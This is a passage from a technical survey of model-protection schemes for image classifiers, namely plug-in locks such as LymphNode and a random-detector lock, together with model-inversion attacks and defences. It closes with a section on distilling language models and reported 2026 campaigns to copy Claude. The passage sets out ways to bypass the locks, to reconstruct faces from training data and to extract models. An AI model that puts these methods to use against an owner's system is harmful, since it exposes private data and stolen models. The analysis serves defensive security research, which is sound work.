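An owner can't use one setting for every model. Perturbing 20% of the channels ruins DenseNet's accuracy for an unauthorised user but lowers ResNet-18's by only about six points. The right setting also depends on the task, since 20% was enough to bring ResNet-18 down to 10.2% on handwritten digits and 8.1% on house numbers, close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes.

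The design of the perturbation matters most for the sturdier networks. Random noise of the same size on the same 60% of ResNet-18's channels left accuracy at 85.4%, while a standard adversarial perturbation restricted to those channels left it at 72.0%. Ranking channels by gradient also helped, producing a gap of about 75 points between authorised and unauthorised users on ResNet-50 with 60% of channels perturbed, compared with 52 for the next-best ranking.

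Some of the published figures are inconsistent. With 40% of ResNet-18's channels perturbed, the gap calculated from the table is 58 points, but a later test of the same network and dataset gives 83, presumably because Pei and colleagues used a stronger perturbation there. In another test, authorised users of a CIFAR10 ResNet-18 get 99.8% accuracy instead of 94.5%, possibly because the images came from the training set.

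### What the extraction test compares

Pei and colleagues attacked a locked ResNet-18 with KnockoffNets, using 60% of the channels and $\lambda = 2$. They ran the same attack against Prediction Poisoning and Categorical Inference Poisoning, two of the output perturbations described earlier, with each applied to every query. The table shows the surrogate's accuracy on CIFAR10.

| Defence | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 10,000 queries | 50,000 queries |
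|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.88% | 56.25% | 66.16% | 85.24% |
| Prediction Poisoning | 25.26% | 32.68% | 38.24% | 45.66% |
| Categorical Inference Poisoning | 28.44% | 35.17% | 42.81% | 48.25% |
| LymphNode | 13.71% | 14.76% | 14.68% | 15.28% |

Against the two output perturbations, the copy keeps improving as the thief sends more queries. Against LymphNode, it barely improves, but it had little to learn because the locked model was right only 16.47% of the time. A surrogate with 15% accuracy has therefore copied the locked model fairly well.

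The compared defences also have different aims. An output perturbation must give useful answers to every customer, including thieves, whereas LymphNode gives them only to people with a credential, which the thief in this test lacked. Putting Prediction Poisoning behind an ordinary login would keep that thief out as well. Pei and colleagues did not test extraction by someone with a credential, whose surrogate would presumably reach the undefended figure of 85.24%. They also list the same victim accuracy, 92.54%, for every defence, so an owner can't tell how much the two output perturbations degrade the answers honest customers receive.

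Even when the thief is an outsider, a locked model's inaccurate answers may still be informative. If the model called every cat a frog and every dog a ship, its accuracy on those animals would be zero, but a thief with a few labelled pictures could work out the substitutions and correct the labels. LymphNode's perturbation is the same for every image, so its errors may well be partly systematic. The locked model's answers were also far from uniform, with an average entropy of 1.35, compared with 2.30 for complete uncertainty between ten classes. Pei and colleagues trained surrogates on the answers as received and did not test a thief who first learns to correct them, as D-DAE does for other defences.

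### How much data the owner needs

LymphNode reached most of its effect on a CIFAR10 ResNet-18 with 50 to 100 calibration images when it perturbed at least 40% of the channels. Pei and colleagues tested 10 to 500 images, at most 1% of the training set.

The calibration images don't have to come from the training set either. To test this, Pei and colleagues computed a perturbation on CIFAR10 and added it to ResNet-18 models trained on CIFAR100 or STL-10. CIFAR100 has images of the same size as CIFAR10 but 100 classes, while STL-10 images are 96 pixels wide instead of 32. The table shows how many points of accuracy a user loses without a credential.

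| Channels perturbed | CIFAR10 model | CIFAR100 model | STL-10 model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 19.3 | 40.8 | 14.7 |
| 40% | 82.8 | 70.0 | 38.4 |
| 60% | 82.9 | 70.7 | 46.1 |
| 80% | 82.7 | 70.7 | 51.3 |

The perturbation transfers well to CIFAR100, but on STL-10, with 60% of channels perturbed, it made only about half of the previously correct answers wrong. An unauthorised user would therefore still have a partly working model. An owner without the original data needs public images that closely resemble it, and should measure the locked model's accuracy before relying on the lock.

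### Guessing, forging and reusing a credential

An unmarked image unlocks the model only if all 32 bits happen to match. If the owner chose the code at random, the probability is

$$2^{-32} \approx \frac{1}{4.3 \text{ billion}}$$

Liu and colleagues checked this kind of estimate in more than 400 million tests. 16-bit codes matched by chance about 0.15 times per 10,000 images, as the formula predicts, and 32-bit codes never matched. Against a 32-bit code, a thief who sends random images would need about 4.3 billion on average to get one unlocked input. That would take more than eight days at the 5,875 images a second that Pei and colleagues measured on a laptop graphics card. The thief also cannot use the marking software's shortcut, because the plug-in does not reveal whether some of the bits are right.

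Pei and colleagues tested a better-informed forger, who had intercepted marked and unmarked versions of 500 images. One attack averages the differences between the two versions and adds the result to new images. The other trains a network to turn unmarked images into marked ones. Neither attack ever produced a valid credential for LymphNode, but both always succeeded against a lock that opens for a fixed 3-by-3 patch.

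These tests are less demanding than they appear. A third lock in the comparison blends the same noise pattern into every image, so averaging 500 differences should recover that pattern almost exactly. But the averaging attack scored 0% against it, which suggests that the attack was poorly implemented. Both attacks also try to generate a new mark, but a forger who has intercepted marked images could copy one instead.

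Copying a mark looks feasible because a first-layer feature depends only on the pixels under its filter. With 3-by-3 filters and four positions, as in the default layout of *LoneNeuron*, the code depends on 36 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR10 image. A thief could paste those pixels from a marked image into any other picture, and the plug-in would read the same 32 bits. To find them, the thief could replace one part of the marked image at a time and see when the model's answers become wrong. Pei and colleagues did not test this, so it is an inference from the design, but an experiment by Liu and colleagues supports it. They used a tool that cuts out and repaints the most influential region of each marked image. The marks still worked in 89% of traffic-sign images and 78% of CIFAR10 images, and failed where the repainted region overlapped the mark.

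If the inference is right, a thief who captures one image has a credential for a whole KnockoffNets attack, and could also obtain one by guessing for eight days. The owner could prevent this by making the code depend on the rest of the picture, as a digital signature depends on the document it signs.

### Compression and 8-bit arithmetic

JPEG compression discards such fine detail and can easily destroy the marks by accident, so Pei and colleagues borrow a remedy from *LoneNeuron*. The software marks the image, compresses it, checks whether the code is still there, and repeats these steps if it is not. At a JPEG quality of 80, 15.6% of credentials survived after 10 rounds and 99.8% after 50. At a quality of 60, 85.6% survived after 50 rounds. In the original experiments, 30 rounds took up to 0.6 seconds for a small traffic-sign image and 3.7 seconds for a larger photograph, which is far too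 slow for marking live video.

Edge devices often store features as 8-bit numbers to save memory and power, and Pei and colleagues acknowledge that this may distort or erase credentials. For example, if features range from −4 to 4, the 256 available values are 1/32 apart. Every feature is then a multiple of 1/32, so its sixth binary digit is always 0. No image can match a code that contains a 1, and the lock would shut out authorised users. An owner could avoid this by running the first layer at full precision, or by reading a coarser digit and accepting more visible marks.

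### Removing LymphNode from a stolen file

Pei and colleagues gave an attacker the locked CIFAR10 model and 10% of the clean training data, but no knowledge of how the plug-in works. After 50 passes of fine-tuning, accuracy on unmarked images recovered to 52.46%. Accuracy recovered about as far with the passport model and two locks based on backdoors. Pei and colleagues conclude that their plug-in resists fine-tuning as well as locks that require retraining.

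The numbers are similar, but a thief doesn't need to fine-tune the model. A locked file still contains all of the original weights, and the perturbation is a separate term, so anyone who can edit the model can restore full accuracy without any data by setting $\lambda$ to zero or making the check always succeed. Pei and colleagues concede that someone with write access could bypass the plug-in, and they suggest disguising the code or using hardware to check that nobody has changed it. They also argue that pruning can't remove the lock without destroying the channels that the model relies on most. That is true if the channels themselves are deleted, but a thief can keep them and delete only what the plug-in adds.

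LymphNode therefore depends entirely on the trusted runtime to protect against theft of the file. With AdvParams and AdaLoc, a thief who takes the file still lacks some of the numbers the model needs.

### A lock built around a random detector

Sutton and colleagues check for a credential by replacing one filter in an early layer with a detector whose weights $v$ form a random direction of length 1. The detector's response to an image $x$ is $v \cdot \phi(x)$, where $\phi(x)$ is the features that reach it. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, a random direction is nearly at right angles to the features of almost all ordinary images, so these images produce only a weak response. The owner sets the detector's bias so that this weak response becomes zero.

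The detector responds strongly only to a specially made input. To make it, the owner fixes the detector at one corner of the image and uses gradients to adjust the pixels there until the response is as large as possible. Authorised users paste the resulting small patch into the same corner of every image.

The detector then has to control the answer. In the simpler version of the lock, the owner reserves one channel in each later layer to carry the detector's signal unchanged to the last layer. There the owner replaces the original bias $b$ with a random vector $d$, which ruins the class scores, and gives the signal the weights

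$$w = \frac{b - d}{\gamma}$$

where $\gamma$ is the strength of the signal when the patch is present. If $W$ and $h$ are the remaining weights and features of the last layer and $g$ is the signal, the class scores are

$$z = Wh + d + g\,w$$

Without the patch, $g = 0$ and the random vector stays. With it, $g = \gamma$, so the last two terms add up to $b$ and the model works normally. (The paper writes $d$ as $su + t$, and its printed formula for $w$ has the wrong sign in front of $t$.)

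For example, suppose an image of a cat gives scores of (4, 2, 1) for cat, dog and truck before the bias is added. The original bias is (0.1, 0, −0.1) and the random vector is (−5, 1, 6). The locked model's scores are (−1, 3, 7), so it classifies the image as a truck. With the patch, the scores are (4.1, 2, 0.9), and the model classifies it as a cat.

This version doesn't suit object detectors, which may recognise a small object from one part of the image and never take the corner into account. For these models, Sutton and colleagues use a squeeze-and-excite block, a common component that averages each channel over the whole image and uses the averages to rescale the channels:

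$$q(x) = \sigma\big(S_2\, R(S_1 \mu(x) + \tau_1) + \tau_2\big)$$

Here $\mu(x)$ contains the channel averages, $S_1$, $S_2$, $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ are weights and biases, $R$ is the ReLU function, and $\sigma$ maps each result to a factor between 0 and 1. The patch raises the average of the detector's channel, so the signal reaches every part of the image. The owner replaces $\tau_2$ with a random vector and uses the signal to cancel it, as before. If the model has no such block, the owner can insert one.

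A detector without the disruption works as a watermark, which Sutton and colleagues call a stain. The owner can connect the detector to any class without training, so that the trigger image always produces a planted answer. In tests on Swin, a type of vision transformer, stains in four different layers changed accuracy by between −1.4% and 0.2%. However, a surrogate would be unlikely to inherit the stain, because the detector does not affect the answers to ordinary images. The method also makes false ownership claims easier, because anyone with a stolen file can add their own stain the same way.

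### Guarantees against accidental unlocking

Sutton and colleagues prove two limits on how often ordinary inputs set off the detector. One follows from the geometry. Let the features have $d$ dimensions (not the vector $d$ above), an average of $\mu$ and variances $\lambda_i$ along their main directions. A random direction picks up an average share of $1/d$ of the total variance, so Chebyshev's inequality gives

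$$P(\text{response} > \Delta) \;\lesssim\; \frac{\sum_i \lambda_i}{d\,(\Delta - \|\mu\|)^2}$$

for any threshold $\Delta$ above $\|\mu\|$. The published version has a more complicated factor that is almost equal to $1/d$ when $d$ is large. A 3-by-3 filter over 64 channels has $d = 576$. If the total variance is also 576 and $\|\mu\| = 5$, the probability of a response above 25 is at most about $1/20^2$, or 0.25%. Early layers apply a filter at thousands of positions per image, though, so a limit of 0.25% per position guarantees little about the whole image.

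The other limit applies to a detector already in place. If $n$ out of $m$ independent samples set it off, then

$$P \le 1 - \sup_{\epsilon > 0}\left(\frac{m - n}{m} - \epsilon\right)\left(1 - 2e^{-2m\epsilon^2}\right)$$

Even with no false alarms, the limit is 4.3% for 2,000 samples and 0.23% for a million. These figures are cautious, and in the experiments no ordinary image produced a stronger response than the trigger. But Sutton and colleagues took many samples from each of 2,000 images, and neighbouring parts of a photograph are not independent.

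Both limits apply only to accidents, not to a thief who searches for a patch. The design may even help that search, because once a patch sets off the detector even weakly, the scores move part of the way back towards normal, and the attacker can tell which changes improve the patch. LymphNode doesn't give this partial feedback, because its code either matches or does not.

### Tests on large image models

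Sutton and colleagues tested larger models than Pei and colleagues did. They locked two ImageNet classifiers, ResNet50 and VGG16, and two object detectors, SSDLite and Faster-RCNN. For each layer they tried, they drew 50 random detectors for the classifiers and 40 for the object detectors. They report that accuracy with the patch stayed close to the original in nearly all cases. Faster-RCNN lost more accuracy, apparently because the signal did not fully cancel the disruption.

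The owner has to choose the layer carefully. Very early layers have too few dimensions for a reliable detector. In later layers, each filter covers more of the image, so the patch is larger and hides more of the image.

Only the convolutional models can be locked without data or training. The versions for vision transformers and image generators are still plug-in locks, but they require more from the owner. For a vision transformer, the owner inserts a whole extra block of layers and finds the disruptive signal by maximising the model's errors on labelled example images. For an image generator, the owner optimises some weights with the help of a second network that judges the pictures.

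The paper includes no extraction test. As with LymphNode, an outsider without the patch would train a copy on the wrong answers. But the simpler lock adds the same vector to every image's scores, so anyone who receives full soft labels can compute the scores from the logarithms of the probabilities, up to a constant, and estimate the shift for each class from some labelled images. Misleading Shift has the same weakness. The attack would fail if the device returned only hard labels, or rounded the probabilities so coarsely that the correct class appeared as zero.

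### Why a stolen copy is easy to repair

Sutton and colleagues argue that a thief with the file cannot remove the disruption, because it has replaced the original bias and nobody can recover that without knowing $\gamma$. Rearranging the formula for $w$ gives

$$b = d + \gamma w$$

and the file contains both $d$ and $w$. A thief who has found the signal's channel therefore lacks only one number and can try different values on a few images. It may be even simpler to set the bias to zero, since the final bias of an image classifier is often small. In the example above, this gives (4, 2, 1), and the model answers "cat" again. The same formula recovers $\tau_2$ in the other version of the lock. These attacks follow from the published algorithms, but Sutton and colleagues did not test them.

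The channel should also be easy to find in the basic design, because its filters pass one signal straight through and multiply everything else by zero. Sutton and colleagues say that a real lock would need disguise, such as small random numbers in place of the zeros, and several detectors that control several disruptions, but they leave this work to others. They also show that attribution maps, which highlight the pixels that influence an answer, don't reveal the detector when the patch is absent. A thief with the file could instead optimise a patch, as the owner did, but for each filter in turn until one unlocks the model.

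The argument that a lock survives fine-tuning is also incomplete. If fine-tuning changes the detector's response by at most $\delta$, the geometric limit still holds with $\Delta - \|\mu\| - \delta$ in place of $\Delta - \|\mu\|$, so ordinary images will still rarely set off the detector. But this doesn't show that the model will stay inaccurate, and a thief who fine-tunes only the last layer would be correcting exactly the numbers that the simpler lock has spoiled.

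The following table compares the two locks, with inferences marked as such.

| | LymphNode | Random-detector lock |
|---|---|---|
| Credential | 32-bit code hidden differently in each image | The same patch in every image |
| Source of the errors | Fixed perturbation of internal features | Random bias in the last layer, or wrong channel scaling |
| Data needed | 50 to 100 similar images | None for convolutional models, labelled images for vision transformers |
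| Largest images tested | 96 pixels wide | Full-size photographs |
| Extraction test | Outsider with up to 50,000 queries | None |
| After capturing one authorised image | Copy the marked pixels (inference) | Copy the patch |
| After stealing the file | Switch off the plug-in | Reset or recalculate the bias (inference) |
| 8-bit arithmetic | May erase the credential | Probably tolerable, because the signal is strong (inference) |

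Of the two, LymphNode probably protects better against an outsider who can only send queries. Its perturbation passes through many layers before it reaches the answer, so the damage is harder to undo than a constant shift in the scores. Its marks are also harder to notice and copy than a visible patch.

Neither lock requires retraining, so an owner can easily give every customer a different credential and replace one that leaks. Sutton and colleagues calculate that the probability of two random detectors overlapping by more than $\theta$ is below $e^{-d\theta^2/2}$, which is about $5 \times 10^{-32}$ for $d = 576$ and $\theta = 0.5$. One customer's patch should therefore never open another customer's model. But two customers who can both read their files could find the lock by comparing them, because everything else would be identical.

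## Protecting training data against model inversion

Pei and colleagues also intend LymphNode to stop model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs private training data. A successful attack on a face-recognition model with one class per person could expose the staff of a secure building.

### How generative inversion works

The basic attack, which adjusts an image pixel by pixel, recovered greyscale faces from shallow networks in 2015 but fails on deep ones, according to *Pseudo Label-Guided Model Inversion Attack via Conditional Generative Adversarial Network* (2023). In *The Secret Revealer* (2019), Zhang, Jia and colleagues found that the search ends in meaningless patterns that the model still labels as the target person. Their own attack searches only among images that look like faces.

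The attacker first trains a generative adversarial network (GAN) on public photographs of faces. The GAN's generator $G$ turns a list of random numbers $z$, called the latent vector, into a face, and its discriminator $D$ scores how real an image looks. The photographs need no labels and don't have to show anyone from the private training set.

The attacker then picks a person and looks for the latent vector that solves

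$$\min_z \; -D(G(z)) - \lambda \log C(G(z))$$

where $C(G(z))$ is the target model's probability that the generated face belongs to that person. The first term penalises unrealistic images, and the second steers the search towards the person. Zhang and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 100, ran 1,500 steps from each of five random starting points, and kept the face with the best second term.

The target model can assign a reconstructed face to the right person even if the face doesn't resemble them, so a separate classifier trained to recognise the same people checks the reconstructions. Top-1 success is the share of reconstructions that this classifier assigns to the right person, and top-5 success is the share for which the right person is among its five highest-scoring identities.

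Zhang and colleagues attacked three networks that each recognised 1,000 celebrities from CelebA, a public collection of faces, with top-1 success of 28% to 46%. Faces generated without using the target model scored 0%, so the likenesses did not come from the generator alone. A later method, the Plug & Play Attack, uses a ready-made high-resolution generator and keeps the faces that the target model still recognises after random cropping and flipping. *Be Careful What You Smooth For* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting, 2023) reports 94.3% top-1 success for this method on a model that recognised 530 celebrities from FaceScrub, another collection of faces. The attacker gets a new image that resembles the person, not a copy of a training photograph.

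### Attackers who see only the answers

Both attacks follow gradients, so the attacker needs the model's weights. Someone who can only send queries has to estimate the gradient instead. One way is to try small random changes to the latent vector and see which of them help:

$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(z + \sigma u_i)\, u_i$$

Here each $u_i$ is a random direction, $\sigma$ is a small step and $L$ is the quantity the attacker wants to minimise. Each estimate takes $n$ queries. With 1,500 steps and 50 queries per step, a single attempt on one person takes 75,000 queries, more than a KnockoffNets attack.

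Other attacks do not use gradients. *Prediction Exposes Your Face* (2024) trains a network to convert the model's list of probabilities into a latent vector. Some attacks need only the top label. They estimate how far a generated face is from the decision boundary and move it deeper into the target's class.

Struppek and colleagues ran several attacks on the same undefended CelebA model, which shows how much access to gradients helps an attacker. The original attack by Zhang and colleagues succeeded 16% of the time, and the best gradient-based attack 73%. An attack that used only probabilities reached 52%, and one that used only labels reached 49%. The comparison is rough because the attacks targeted different numbers of people, but keeping the weights secret clearly doesn't prevent inversion.

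### LymphNode against two older defences

Pei and colleagues tested LymphNode against a query-only version of the attack by Zhang and colleagues, estimating gradients as above. They targeted 50 randomly chosen people in a CelebA classifier and compared LymphNode with Categorical Inference Poisoning and Prediction Poisoning, which alter the returned probabilities.

| Defence | Top-1 success | Top-5 success | Time per query |
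|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.71% | 91.32% | 0.082 ms |
| Categorical Inference Poisoning | 44.30% | 48.23% | 0.110 ms |
| LymphNode | 4.17% | 11.22% | 0.088 ms |
| Prediction Poisoning | 3.02% | 8.77% | 0.308 ms |

Prediction Poisoning (2019) gave the best measured protection, but its lead over LymphNode is only about one percentage point, which is too small to rank the two on 50 people. LymphNode is faster. The reported times must be averages over large batches, because the same plug-in added about a millisecond when Pei and colleagues timed single queries.

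Pei and colleagues describe the attack's top-1 and top-5 success rates against LymphNode as near random guessing. The accuracy of that description depends on how many people the classifier can recognise, which they do not state. With the usual 1,000 people, guessing would give 0.1% for top-1 and 0.5% for top-5, so the attack did about 42 and 22 times better than chance. With only 50 people, guessing would give 2% and 10%, and the description would be fair for top-5 but would understate the attack's top-1 success.

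With exact gradients and 1,000 people to tell apart, Zhang and colleagues got above 46% only when the attacker already had a blurred or partly masked photograph of the person. Pei and colleagues mention no such photograph and used estimated gradients, so their 82.71% against the undefended model is surprisingly high. This suggests that their classifier had far fewer classes, though a stronger generator might also explain the result.

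Top-1 success may also understate how much training data leaks despite LymphNode. If its fixed perturbation makes the model consistently confuse person A with person B, an attacker who targets A could reconstruct B's face. The evaluation would count that attack as a failure even though it exposed B's face.

As in the extraction test, the attacker has no credential, and an authorised user would be able to query the undefended model. Prediction Poisoning has a different weakness, since it does not protect against a label-only attack if the owner sets it to preserve the top class.

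### Defences built into training

Differential privacy is the standard formal privacy guarantee for training data. It adds noise during training so that the finished model depends very little on any single example. Zhang and colleagues found that differential privacy barely hindered inversion on handwritten digits, even at a strict privacy setting. It hides whether a particular image was in the training set, but an inversion attacker wants to know what a whole class looks like.

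Researchers have therefore designed defences specifically against inversion. Mutual Information Defense (MID) penalises the model during training for carrying information about the input beyond what the prediction needs. In outline, the owner minimises

$$L_{CE} + \beta\, I(X; Z)$$

where $L_{CE}$ is the ordinary cross-entropy, $I(X; Z)$ is an estimate of the information that the internal features $Z$ contain about the image $X$, and $\beta$ sets the strength. Bilateral Dependency Optimization (BiDO) uses two terms of this kind. One weakens the statistical dependence between the image and the features, and the other strengthens the dependence between the features and the output, to protect accuracy.

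TL-DMI, a defence based on transfer learning, starts from a network already trained on public images. The owner freezes the early layers and trains only the deeper ones on private data, so the private data affects fewer weights.

Negative label smoothing changes the training labels. If $y$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the other $C - 1$, the smoothed label is

$$y' = (1 - \alpha)\, y + \frac{\alpha}{C}$$

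With three classes and $\alpha = -0.3$, the label (1, 0, 0) becomes (1.2, −0.1, −0.1). No probability can reach 1.2, so training keeps pushing the model towards higher confidence. The model ends up highly confident on almost any input, and an attacker's search changes direction erratically and settles far from the real faces. Ordinary label smoothing, a common technique with a positive $\alpha$, has the opposite effect. In tests by Struppek and colleagues, it raised attack success on CelebA from 81.8% to 92.9%, so some owners may have unknowingly made their models easier to invert.

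Trap-MID plants a backdoor in the model for each person. A trigger pattern makes the model classify an input as that person, and an attacker trying to reconstruct the person's face tends to find the pattern first.

All five defences need the labelled private data and a training run, so an owner can't add them to a finished model. They add little or no computation to each query. Their main drawback is lower accuracy. On FaceScrub, Struppek and colleagues found that negative label smoothing cut attack success from 94.3% to 14.3% but lowered accuracy from 94.9% to 91.5%. It also made the model's confidence scores less trustworthy. On CelebA, BiDO at its strongest setting cut attack success to 8.1%, but accuracy fell from 87.1% to 58.6%, which would make the model useless for most purposes.

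Protection also varies with the set-up. On one CelebA network, DenseNet-121, negative label smoothing lowered attack success only from 76.5% to 72.7%, and it barely affected the label-only attack, whose success rate went from 49.0% to 48.7%. The results for MID conflict. Struppek and colleagues found that it left attack success on FaceScrub at 92.0%, while Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026), in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy*, measured 39.1% with the same type of network and the same attack. The two teams presumably trained the defence with different settings.

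### Two small changes to the attack

Most of these figures come from attacks with fixed settings. In *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026) tested how much protection would remain if the attacker adjusted those settings. They compared 13 ways of training a model: nine defences, no defence, and three general-purpose training methods. They kept the models and the face generator fixed and changed two things in the Plug & Play Attack.

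One change was to the loss that guides the search. With ordinary cross-entropy, the gradient on the target person's score is $p - 1$, where $p$ is the model's probability for that person. It vanishes as $p$ approaches 1, so the search stalls on an overconfident model. Smith and colleagues borrowed the remedy from the defence itself and gave the attacker a negatively smoothed label. With $\alpha = -0.05$ and 530 people, the gradient becomes

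$$p - \left(1.05 - \frac{0.05}{530}\right) \approx p - 1.05$$

which stays at about −0.05 even when the model is certain. They also tried plain cross-entropy in place of the attack's usual loss. The other change was to make the initial learning rate, which controls the size of each step, ten times larger.

The table gives top-1 success for a ResNet-152, a large image network. The adapted figure is the best result across the standard attack and its two changed versions.

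| Training method | FaceScrub accuracy | Standard attack | Adapted attack | CelebA accuracy | Standard attack | Adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 94.3% | 82.3% | 96.9% | 84.5% | 45.9% | 69.5% |
| MID | 95.0% | 39.1% | 59.0% | 80.2% | 47.4% | 78.1% |
| BiDO | 92.0% | 75.4% | 87.6% | 74.7% | 36.2% | 52.1% |
| TL-DMI | 89.1% | 15.1% | 45.9% | 81.4% | 28.1% | 51.3% |
| Negative label smoothing | 91.1% | 10.5% | 69.2% | 80.5% | 34.0% | 35.9% |
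| Trap-MID | 92.6% | 40.1% | 87.3% | 80.6% | 9.2% | 30.2% |

On FaceScrub, negative label smoothing went from being the strongest defence in the table to failing more than two-thirds of the time. Trap-MID leaked more under the adapted attack than an undefended model did under the standard one. Struppek and colleagues had tested a higher learning rate and a cross-entropy loss against their own defence but, according to Smith and colleagues, never combined them.

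The defences still give some protection. The undefended model also leaks more under the adapted attack, and compared with that model, TL-DMI still halves the success rate on FaceScrub. On CelebA, the success rate against negative label smoothing barely changed, and Trap-MID kept success below half of the undefended rate. The changes also helped the attacker much less when Smith and colleagues applied them to a newer attack, IF-GMI. There, they severely weakened only negative label smoothing, against which success rose from 8.7% to 53.2%.

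The scores also depend on which classifier evaluates the reconstructions. When Smith and colleagues replaced the evaluation classifier with one trained to resist adversarial images, measured success against one model rose from 43.0% to 90.1% on the same reconstructions, while for the undefended model it fell from 82.3% to 46.3%. A single success rate therefore can't establish how recognisable the faces are to a person.

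### Privacy and adversarial robustness

Torp and colleagues doubt that MID, BiDO and TL-DMI work for the reasons their designers gave. BiDO is supposed to reduce the dependence between images and features, but it didn't by its own measure. When they retrained it so that the measure fell, from about 74 to 2 in the first group of layers, attack success rose slightly, from 78.0% to 81.5%.

In another experiment, a model trained on randomly shuffled labels memorised almost the whole training set, yet the attack failed. This experiment is less convincing because, with shuffled labels, no class corresponds to one person, so there is no single face to reconstruct.

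The researchers' own explanation is based on the kind of features a model uses. Some features, such as the shape of a nose, are visible to people and survive small changes to the image. Others are faint patterns that predict the right class but that nobody would notice, and a tiny change can destroy them. A model that relies on faint patterns can still be accurate, but an attacker who inverts it recovers nothing that looks like the person. It is also easy to fool with small changes to the image, which means it has low adversarial robustness.

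To test this directly, Torp and colleagues trained models to depend on fragile features, and attack success fell from 84% to 6.5%. In the later study by Smith and colleagues, such a model kept 94.1% accuracy on FaceScrub, and the adapted attack succeeded 5.8% of the time, no better than the standard one. This is good evidence that relying on fragile features can make a model more private. However, negative label smoothing looked nearly as strong until someone found the right adjustment to the attack, and the adapted attack's two changes were not designed for this model.

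Smith and colleagues argue that the trade-off is general. They fitted a formula that predicts attack success from accuracy and robustness, using 16 models that had either no defence or one of MID, BiDO and TL-DMI. They then applied it to 32 models trained in other ways. The formula explained the results moderately well with the standard attack and judge (a pseudo-$R^2$ of 0.60, where 1 is perfect), and better with the adapted attack and the robust judge (0.74). The relationship is strong but allows exceptions, and Smith and colleagues leave open whether a practical defence could avoid the trade-off.

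The loss of robustness may be smaller than it sounds. The formula uses changes of at most 0.0025 per pixel, which is less than one brightness level in an ordinary image file if pixel values run from 0 to 1. With changes of up to 0.031, or about eight levels, attackers fooled the undefended models every time, and a model that easy to fool has little robustness to lose. The trade-off matters more to owners who have used adversarial training, which makes a model robust by training it on altered images.

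### What plug-in defences can protect

Output perturbations and LymphNode do not change the model's features, which still contain information about people's faces. One advantage is that an owner could add either defence to a robust model and keep its robustness for authorised users, because these defences work by withholding accurate answers.

But this protection depends on the attacker not having the weights. Anyone who has them can ignore an output perturbation, which isn't stored in the model file, or switch off LymphNode's added term, and then run the strongest gradient-based attack on the original model. MID, TL-DMI and the other training-time defences remain in the weights, and the attacks in the last table are for an attacker who has those weights. Locks that damage the file, such as AdvParams, fall between these two groups, since a thief has to repair the model first.

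Plug-ins have also been tested less thoroughly. Pei and colleagues tested forgers and thieves who fine-tune the model, but not an inversion attacker who adapts to the lock. Their 4.17%, like the 10.5% for negative label smoothing, was measured against an attack with fixed settings. An adaptive attacker could try a different loss or step size, average more queries per estimate, or use labels alone. The most direct attack on LymphNode would be to copy the credential from one intercepted image into every generated face, which would probably unlock the model.

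### Inverting a surrogate

An attacker who lacks the weights could also train a surrogate and invert it, computing exact gradients without further queries to the owner's model. The same 50,000 queries would be enough to target every person in the model, while estimating gradients might take more than that for each person. The queries could also be ordinary photographs, which are hard for PRADA and similar detectors to flag, whereas gradient estimates require many nearly identical images. *Label-Only Model Inversion Attacks via Knowledge Transfer* (2023) applies the related idea of knowledge transfer to models that return only labels.

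A surrogate can't contain more information about the private faces than the victim's answers it was trained on. The success of inverting a surrogate should therefore depend on how faithfully it copies the victim, so a defence against extraction should also limit this kind of inversion. The surrogates that Pei and colleagues extracted from a locked CIFAR10 model were little better than guessing, and a face-recognition surrogate that poor would probably reveal little. Prediction Poisoning left the thief with a much more accurate surrogate, so it may protect less well against inversion through a surrogate than against direct inversion.

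A surrogate might even get around a defence built into training. Negative label smoothing and Trap-MID mislead a search through the protected model, but the surrogate is a different network with its own gradients. If it learns from public faces which features go with which person, it may rely on visible features where the original did not. Smith and colleagues attacked only the protected models, so their results do not show whether a surrogate would get around these defences.

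## Copying language models through their answers

Most of the defences described so far protect classifiers, which return a list of probabilities that the owner can alter. A language model also computes probabilities, at each step assigning one to every token (a word or part of a word) in a vocabulary of perhaps 100,000. The server draws a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process, but the customer usually receives only the finished text.

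Each token is in effect a hard label. This does little to stop a thief, because one query can return thousands of tokens, and text is exactly what language models learn from. To copy a model (the "teacher"), the thief collects its answers and fine-tunes another model (the "student") to minimise

$$-\sum_t \log p(x_{t+1} \mid x_{1:t};\, \theta_S)$$

where $x_{1:t}$ is the text so far, $x_{t+1}$ is the token that the teacher chose next, and $\theta_S$ are the student's weights. Developers use the same loss to train on human writing, so the answers are ready to use as training data. The owner cannot spoil them without also spoiling what honest customers pay for.

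Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* explains that this reasoning is especially valuable for training another model because it can contain information that the final answer leaves out. Most newer defences therefore try to protect the reasoning and leave the answers alone.

### The campaigns reported in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of copying its Claude models on an industrial scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes over 13 million exchanges with Claude to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The more than 16 million exchanges came through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of under 700 per account.

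Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies used proxy services that open accounts in bulk and resell access. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with other customers' traffic. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Seven months later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described further campaigns by seven Chinese companies:

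| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | What Anthropic alleges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Made Claude write out its reasoning, then trained Qwen models on it |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | Forwarded its own customers' requests to Claude and kept some of the exchanges |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Did the same with selected customers' requests |
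| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | Extracted reasoning, and used Claude to clean it and grade other outputs |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Replayed its customers' conversations through Claude |
| SenseTime | Not stated | Not stated | Bought transcripts of other people's exchanges with Claude |
| MiniMax | Not stated | Not stated | Ran a proxy service through a shell company, apparently to collect exchanges |

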